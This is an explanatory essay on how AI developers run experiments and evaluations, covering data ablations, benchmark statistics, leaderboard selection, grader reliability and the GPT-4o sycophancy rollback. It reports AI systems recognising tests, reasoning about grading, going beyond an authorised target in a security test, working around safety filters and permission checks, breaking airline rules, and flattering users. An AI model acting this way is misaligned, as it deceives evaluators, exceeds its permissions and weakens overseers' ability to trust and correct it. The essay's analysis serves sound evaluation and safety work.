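If a company trains a large model on the recipe that won its small trials and likes the result, it never learns how the losing recipe would have performed at that scale. To make such comparisons possible, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 versions of the training data. They used three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the text, for a total of 1,050 models. The project took about 820,000 hours of chip time.

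Magnusson and colleagues compared every pair of data recipes and checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. With models of 150 million parameters, this held for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 25 recipes make 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices would be wrong. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size.

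The 80% figure is encouraging, but it covers less than a sevenfold increase in scale, from 150 million parameters to 1 billion. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and its developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion. Frontier companies may have better methods than those in *DataDecide*, but they also have to extrapolate much further.

Some of the wrong choices probably made little difference. For some recipes, changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to two percentage points, so many errors may involve recipes that are nearly tied. The 80% figure does not reflect how much worse the chosen recipe was.

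How well small models identify the best data depends heavily on the test. They ranked data reliably on easy science questions but did little better than chance on two maths benchmarks. Models that small get almost every maths problem wrong, so their scores contain hardly any information. Some tests can be improved by measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of only counting right answers. This change took two programming tests from nearly useless to about 80% accurate, but it did not make the maths tests useful. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries another approach, giving small models hints of varying strength and using the pattern of their scores to predict how larger models will do without hints.

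In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which benchmarks would rank models reliably. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is how much one model's score varies across the last few checkpoints of its training, also relative to the average. On one set of science questions, a model's accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points in its final 30 checkpoints, although the model had hardly changed. The ratio of signal to noise predicted a benchmark's reliability fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct choices, but neither quantity was predictive alone.

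A team can use this finding straight away by averaging scores over several checkpoints or dropping the noisiest parts of a test. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks worked better with fewer than half their questions. However, their study isn't an independent check on *DataDecide*, because it uses the same models for this comparison and several people worked on both.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), a study from MIT and collaborators, covers a wider range of models and fits more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. It recommends using the losses that models report partway through training as well as at the end, which greatly improves the fit without requiring extra training. Predictions are usually most accurate when the test models are close in size to the target. However, training several small models can be a better use of compute than training one larger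 model, because the random seed can make the loss from a single run unusually high or low. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which applies scaling laws to insurance pricing, follows the warning about seeds by training every model five times.

Companies rarely publish enough for others to check their scaling curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omitted details needed to reproduce them. It also varied the choices researchers make when fitting a curve and showed that reasonable analysts could reach significantly different conclusions.

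### Gains that grow with scale

Small trials have a more basic weakness if an improvement helps a large model more than a small one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain by removing well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100.

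The improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate efficiency gains and got 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times more efficient than the older baseline design. A company that tests one change at a time and multiplies the gains will therefore overestimate their combined effect, which is a good reason to test the changes together as well.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. To reach a fairly easy level of performance, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a harder level, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and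 the move from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's, which both become more valuable as compute grows.

Suppose a new method uses 10% less compute than the baseline in a small trial, and its efficiency relative to the baseline doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. In the trial, it is about 1.1 times as efficient as the baseline, a difference that could easily be noise. In a run a million times larger, it would be almost nine times as efficient. Another method might start out 20% less efficient than the baseline and, following the same pattern, become more than six times as efficient in the large run. A team that rejects whatever hurts a small model would never find out. A company can reduce this risk by testing each promising idea at several sizes and looking at the trend, but each larger size takes far more compute than the last. This favours companies with the most compute, which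 have enough to look for such ideas as well as use them.

The true share could be well above or below 88%. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to budgets at least hundreds of thousands of times larger, the sort of extrapolation that went wrong for Kaplan. They acknowledge that their numbers are sensitive to the LSTM's slope and that better settings might have improved the LSTM's results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged this kind of improvement negligible, based on a statistical analysis of published models, but the controlled experiments seem better suited to the question because they hold more things constant.

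### What the experiments cost

Hugging Face has published a full account of one small project, SmolLM3. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which used 26% of the project's 437,760 chip-hours. The final run used 63%, and restarting and debugging used the remaining 11%. The team still had to restart the run after 1 trillion tokens because of a problem that had not appeared at smaller scale.

Marin, an open lab that began at Stanford University, goes further and logs every experiment publicly as it happens on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can check whether a result came before the decision it supposedly informed. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model by starting with a solid recipe, measuring a great deal and changing course during the run when necessary. Problems inevitably arise when a team first trains at a new scale,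 so some choices about the recipe have to wait until the large run has begun.

Frontier companies don't publish such records, but their spending gives a rough idea of how much they explore. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of that to the final runs of released models. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

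OpenAI spent the other 90% on generating training data, basic research and models it never released, as well as on experiments like the ones at Hugging Face. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread some costs over time. The SmolLM3 figures cover a single project that began with a recipe from an earlier model, so its higher share for the final run is unsurprising. OpenAI's split may also have changed, because Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, OpenAI spent several times more on finding out what to train, and on other research, than on training the models it released.

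### False improvements

A company that tests many ideas will adopt some that don't work, even if it runs every test properly. Suppose staff propose 1,000 changes to a recipe, of which 50 help and the other 950 make no difference. Each test detects a real improvement 80% of the time (its power) and wrongly approves a useless change 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). The tests will approve 40 of the 50 real improvements and about 48 of the 950 useless changes, so more than half of the approved changes will make no difference.

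A second test with new seeds can remove most of the false improvements. If it has the same power and error rate as the first, 32 of the 40 real improvements pass, along with only two or three of the 48 false ones. The company has to rerun only 88 changes, but it loses eight good ideas on top of the ten that the first round missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false improvement does. A harmless one mostly clutters the recipe, but one that causes trouble at full scale could spoil a run that takes months.

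AI agents that propose and run experiments could change these numbers in either direction. If agents test 10,000 changes and their ideas are as good as the staff's, the company gets 400 real improvements and 475 false ones. The proportion of real improvements is the same as before, but there are ten times as many results to sort through. People usually try their best ideas first, though, so the additional ideas may be worse. If only 100 of the 10,000 changes truly help, 80 real improvements and 495 false ones will pass the tests, so only 14% of the changes that pass will be real.

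Agents can also raise the false-positive rate itself. An agent that analyses a useless change in 20 independent ways and reports the best result has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success at the 5% level. Preregistration would prevent this, and it should be easier to impose on agents than on researchers, since the company can lock in the analysis code before the agent sees any data.

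The company can also use the same cheap labour to check results more often. In the example with 100 good ideas among 10,000, a second round of tests raises the share of passing ideas that are real improvements from 14% to 72%, and a third raises it to about 98%. After three rounds the company would have about 51 real improvements and one false positive, compared with the 32 real improvements that staff found in two rounds.

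Agents save researchers' time, but each test still needs chips, which limits how far a company can pursue improvements whose value depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as a company has the training compute to exploit them. Automated research could then greatly improve algorithms, but the company's models wouldn't benefit until it had more compute. The paper also points out that this dependence on scale might partly reflect what researchers have been looking for. Companies have had more compute every year, so their researchers have had good reason to search for methods that work best at large scale. Agents with plenty of time and few chips might find methods that help small models more.

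## How reliable the test scores behind decisions are

A team that compares two training recipes or two finished models usually compares their benchmark scores. Each score is an estimate, because the questions on a benchmark are only a sample of those that could have been asked. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic explained how to account for this uncertainty with methods that other sciences have long used. He objected to a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top score in bold without checking whether luck could explain the lead.

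### When a three-point lead is real

Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right and its successor gets 83%. The scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the 3-point gap would have a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so the lead would be about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much 22% of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of at least about two standard errors, which luck alone produces about 5% of the time.

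But both models answered the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to tell the models apart. The successor got 415 right and the older model 400. If the successor correctly answered 30 questions that the older model missed, and missed 15 that the older model got right, its lead of 15 depends on only 45 questions. The standard error of the lead is then about √45, or 6.7 questions. The lead is 2.2 standard errors, which is above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

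| Correlation between the models' answers | Questions gained | Questions lost | Standard error of the gap | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as for separate samples) | 83 | 68 | 2.5 points | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 30 | 1.7 points | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 1.3 points | 2.2 |

According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarises Miller's paper, the correlation between frontier models' answers on popular tests is between 0.3 and 0.7. Depending on the correlation, published scores of 80% and 83% could be good or quite weak evidence of an improvement. The company can find out which from the individual answers it already has, but readers who see only the two percentages can't.

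Related questions, by contrast, increase the standard error. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. One such test, DROP, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. On a maths test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. If the 500 questions in the example came in groups that doubled the standard error, even the lead of 2.2 standard errors would shrink to 1.1.

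A team can work out beforehand whether a test has enough questions to detect a given difference in scores. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. When there are few questions, asking each one several times helps. In an example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The gaps between leading models are often much smaller. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the five best models on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other in data up to March 2026.

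### What companies publish with their scores

Two years after Miller's paper, companies follow its advice unevenly. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that developers' charts include error bars more often than before, but still inconsistently. Almost all of these bars extend one standard error on each side of the score. A range that wide contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers may well assume the 95% customary in other fields.

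Other basic details are often missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of public test results, found that 96.5% of 50,461 reported results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second measurement to compare it with.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave outsiders an unusual view of how much published test scores can change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's listed rate of hallucination (making things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On a hard maths test, the score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said it had made the changes to give its best estimates. It also said that most evaluations have noise "within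 a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run.

That candid answer means customers can learn very little from a lead of two or three points in a launch post, but it doesn't explain a drop of almost ten points in a competitor's score. Still, some of the revisions favoured Anthropic, and a benchmark specialist at another company told Forlini that late changes were normal. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that OpenAI did not give the number of items in the hallucination test in its system card. A rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 0.9 points with 500 items and 0.3 points with 5,000.

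Even a correct standard error doesn't account for differences in how people set up a test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the computing resources available during Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether models can complete programming tasks on a computer, moved scores by six points. The software that connects a model to its tools can affect scores much more. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful version. Both results could be accurate, but to know how its product will perform, a company needs the result from the set-up that resembles the product.

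Sometimes testers can't easily tell which model they are scoring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety filters intercepted some test prompts. In Anthropic's apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them, and testers had to search separate logs to find out where this happened. Customers who connected their own software got a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure or pass the prompt to Opus 4.8, so two careful testers could publish different scores for the same product.

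### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by a score calculated from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic groups.

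If all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would still differ by luck. Each has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level, but the chance that at least one does is about 46%. On average, the highest of 27 independent scores would be 2.0 standard errors too high. For models whose true score is 80% on a 500-question test, that is 3.6 percentage points, more than the lead in the earlier example.

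The calculation assumes that luck affects each version separately. This fits Chatbot Arena reasonably well, since each version collects its own votes. If all 27 versions answered the same fixed list of questions, an easy list would raise every score, so picking the highest would inflate the result less. Meta's versions probably also differed in quality, so the winner may have scored highest partly because it was better.

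Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise, but a company allowed to hide the lower score would have gained four places without having a better model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less helpful for judging the size of the effect, because the reported gain is about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

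Companies with more models on the Arena also collect more of its users' prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's post-training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. That is a reason to be cautious about their account of the site's motives, but it doesn't undermine the experiment with identical copies, which anyone with access could repeat.

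Testing 27 versions and choosing the best is reasonable, and companies do this whenever they develop a model. But the winning score is partly luck, so it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of how good the winner is. A new round of votes on the chosen version would remove the effect of that luck, just as a second test catches false improvements in a training recipe. Singh and colleagues also want the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

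### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and announced that one of the models, Maverick, had reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta acknowledged in a note in the announcement that the ranked version was an experimental one it had tuned for conversation. A few days later, the site tested the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a customised model.

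Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Yann LeCun, by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His remark carries some weight because he had been a senior insider, but he had left unhappy with Meta's new direction in AI and offered no figures.

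Luck in choosing among 27 versions could have added perhaps 20 points to the Arena score, which is unlikely to explain a difference of thirty places. The more important cause was probably that Meta submitted a different model from the one it released, since a model tuned to please voters can be better at pleasing them. The score may have been accurate for the model tested, and readers could not have learned from a standard error that it was a different model. If LeCun's description is right, the combined results were even more misleading. No single model had achieved all of them, so customers who chose Llama 4 because of them could not have got a model that performed that well on every test.

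### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are said to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.

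A test can look relevant and still be misleading. For example, students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real work. Almost half of researchers' definitions of the quality they were testing were contested, as with "harmlessness".

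These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers published papers from 2018 to 2024, so it doesn't measure how well companies design their private tests. But some of the best-known benchmarks come from this literature, and their weaknesses affect the scores companies get when they use them.

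Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and each should agree less with a benchmark of something else. Capability benchmarks often didn't show this difference. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. A chart with separate columns for reasoning and knowledge may therefore show much the same ability twice, and leading in both may be weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems.

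Safety tests had the opposite problem. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety quality often ranked models differently, so a company could reach a different conclusion by choosing another test. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement doesn't make a test invalid, because two tests can use different but sensible definitions of a quality such as bias. But a company should say which definition it used before it describes a model as safer.

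One of their results concerns a bias test used in system cards, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which checks whether models fall back on stereotypes when they answer questions about people. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. A new model could therefore appear less biased because it had become better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias measure in recent commercial releases. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still includes BBQ, though alongside a separate assessment of political even-handedness.

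### Human and automated graders

Many tests of AI agents have no simple answer key, so people or other models have to grade the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers had scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026 for qualities such as speech delay, conversation structure and sound. The average scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. A manager looking at them would have concluded that months of engineering work had not improved Zara.

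A stricter reviewer had joined in May. When the two main reviewers scored interviews from the same batch, the new one's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. Zhang and Esposito used these overlapping batches to estimate each reviewer's strictness and subtract its effect from the scores. After this adjustment, the agent's scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The original reviewer had scored every batch, and those scores alone also rose clearly.

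The new reviewer was stricter only about some things. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations on speech delay, probably because reviewers have to judge how long a pause is too long, but the two reviewers agreed closely about whether the video had frozen. The new reviewer also flagged fewer critical failures. Subtracting one overall number would have left some parts of the score wrong and might have sent engineers to fix the wrong problem.

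Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which supports the adjusted result. But the mix of candidates was changing at the same time, and the researchers could not use the recordings to rule this out as a cause. The firm is not a frontier company, but the same problem would arise anywhere that graders change, including automated ones. A company that replaces its grading model with a newer one needs to have both versions grade some of the same answers before it compares old scores with new ones.

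Automated graders can be very consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent could change airline or shop records. A language model read each transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the records, in only 56.2% of conversations.

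Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The automated judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the set-up, and a stronger model passed six. When Im gave the stronger model the written rules, it caught all 11 but also wrongly failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

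A short program with no language model caught all 11 by checking whether the records had changed when they shouldn't have. Its advantage was that the benchmark specified whether a change was due, which a real airline wouldn't know for every call. Eleven cases are also too few to give a precise error rate. Still, the judge's failure is understandable, because these conversations ended politely and a transcript that reads well is poor evidence of what happened in the database. More judgements would have made the score more precise but no more accurate.

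### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, which is becoming harder to assume. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained in the system card (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the model had often said it was being tested. The scenarios were many variations on three stories, so the company expected that the model had usually recognised them as tests even when it didn't say so.

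Anthropic disclosed the omission and gave a good reason for it, though leaving out a result can look like selective reporting. Test awareness has remained a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Patterns inside its network also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

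OpenAI faced the same difficulty with its main evidence that Astra was well behaved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

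A 48-point difference is far too large to be luck, but its cause is uncertain. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the set-up was contrived and easy to recognise, and notes that in half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming", a broad term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task.

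Astra also behaved well in the other half, which is some evidence of a real improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. If a company runs 200 scenarios and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, although the usual formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. If the model knew it was being tested in half of the scenarios, only the other 100 are informative about real use, and the limit rises to 3%. If it silently recognised those too, the test sets no limit on the failure rate in real use, and adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help.

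OpenAI changed its description within a week. In a note dated 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it together with the findings on test recognition. This is much more careful than the zero reported in the launch post, but OpenAI had already released the model when it added the note.

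Companies can also monitor how models behave in real work, where there may be fewer signs of a test for them to recognise. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If a model misbehaved that rarely in each of a test's 500 scenarios, the test would have less than a 5% chance of catching it even once, whether or not the model suspected it was being tested. But monitoring can find such behaviour only after staff have started using the model, so it can inform the decision to release the model publicly but not the earlier decision to let staff use it. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning a weaker guide to whether the model has noticed a test.

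## Cases in which an experiment changed a decision, or misled one

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT because its tests had gone well, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company then published an account of what its staff knew when they decided to release the update, which outsiders rarely get to see. With that account, readers can ask whether the results came before the decision, whether different results would have changed it, and whether the tests measured what the decision depended on. The same questions apply to a research programme that Google DeepMind cut back, a change in how Anthropic trains Claude, and a model that OpenAI held back in autumn 2026.

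### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Staff tested many small changes to post-training separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the combined model for launch. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, scores each answer using several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight staff give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

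The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. Suppose the older signals score a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training then favours the frank answer only until the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total reward, when it starts to favour the flattering one.

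In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes in a model update, including changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of helping them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have produced a fault that the separate tests hadn't shown.

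Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, as well as safety evaluations that could block a release. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. Experienced staff also talked to each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Once a model had been through its safety checks and looked like an improvement, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. Staff then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

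The offline results for OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

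OpenAI says it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' impressions and launching it because of the numbers. It launched, citing users' positive response. So the result came before the decision, and a bad A/B result would very probably have changed it. By those two measures, this is one of the clearest known examples of an experiment shaping a release, although the decision was wrong, as OpenAI itself says.

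### Too much data or the wrong data

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same title, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. On this reading, OpenAI trusted its data too much and discounted a problem that the people who knew the model best had noticed, because they couldn't quantify it.

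The other reading is that OpenAI measured the wrong thing. Its A/B test could measure whether users liked the model, but the decision depended on whether the model was good for them. This is a failure of construct validity, and a larger test of the same kind would have repeated it. The test was also a poor check on the new reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on that measure whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

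Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and the A/B test approves 90% of updates whether or not they flatter users. An update that passes still has a 10% chance of being faulty, however many users take part. If the testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 10% of good ones, an update that passes but makes them uneasy has a 40% chance of being faulty. A vague impression from a few people can therefore be better evidence of a fault than a precise measurement of something else. But if the testers also feel uneasy about half of the good updates, the chance is only about 12%. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had raised false alarms, so we can't tell how much weight their warning deserved at the time.

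The second reading explains more. If OpenAI had only trusted its data less, it would have known that something was wrong but not what, and a company that blocks every update somebody dislikes will block many good ones. The first reading still has merit, because no set of tests covers everything and a company needs a rule for when its tests and testers disagree.

OpenAI's account of the choice leaves out a third option, which was to turn the testers' unease into a hypothesis and test it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to public datasets for measuring sycophancy, and running one would have been a small effort compared with the consequences of launching the wrong model. An empirical culture should be good at this step. Haste may explain why nobody took it. Georgetown Law, citing the Financial Times, notes that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety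 testing that month, though this doesn't show that anyone rushed this update.

### The rollback and the new rule

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one exchange that Georgetown Law describes, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. On Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

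An A/B test would probably have missed conversations like that even with a better measure. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 had such a conversation, that would be 50,000 people. A test with 20,000 users would include about two of them, and both might have clicked thumbs-up.

OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and might let volunteers try some models early. The blocking rule is good, but a firm could formally comply with it and still overrule its testers every time. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes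 or arranged for independent checks of them. Outsiders also did not know who had approved the April launch or what scores the update had needed to pass.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had to decide whether to keep improving a method called the sparse autoencoder. The team had invested heavily in the method and had published more than 400 sparse autoencoders the year before in a free collection called Gemma Scope.

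At each step of its work, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the given text, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards the network for reconstructing the activations accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so almost all the *f*s are zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept a person could recognise, such as legal language or an intention to cause harm.

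Many people judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how easily a person could describe their patterns. These measures don't establish whether sparse autoencoders are useful for anything. In March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of all the activations. There was good reason to expect the sparse autoencoder to do better, because if its patterns were real concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them should have been less likely to rely on accidental features of the training examples.

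The linear probe did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single pattern from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 patterns did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training sparse autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the reconstruction lost some of the information the task needed.

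The team announced that it would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but keep them as a tool. It cited parallel work as well as its own experiment. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared them with simpler classifiers on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage. Two members of the Google DeepMind team were co-authors, so this evidence was only partly independent. *AxBench*, from a group at Stanford, found that sparse autoencoders weren't competitive with simple methods for detecting concepts or for steering a model's behaviour.

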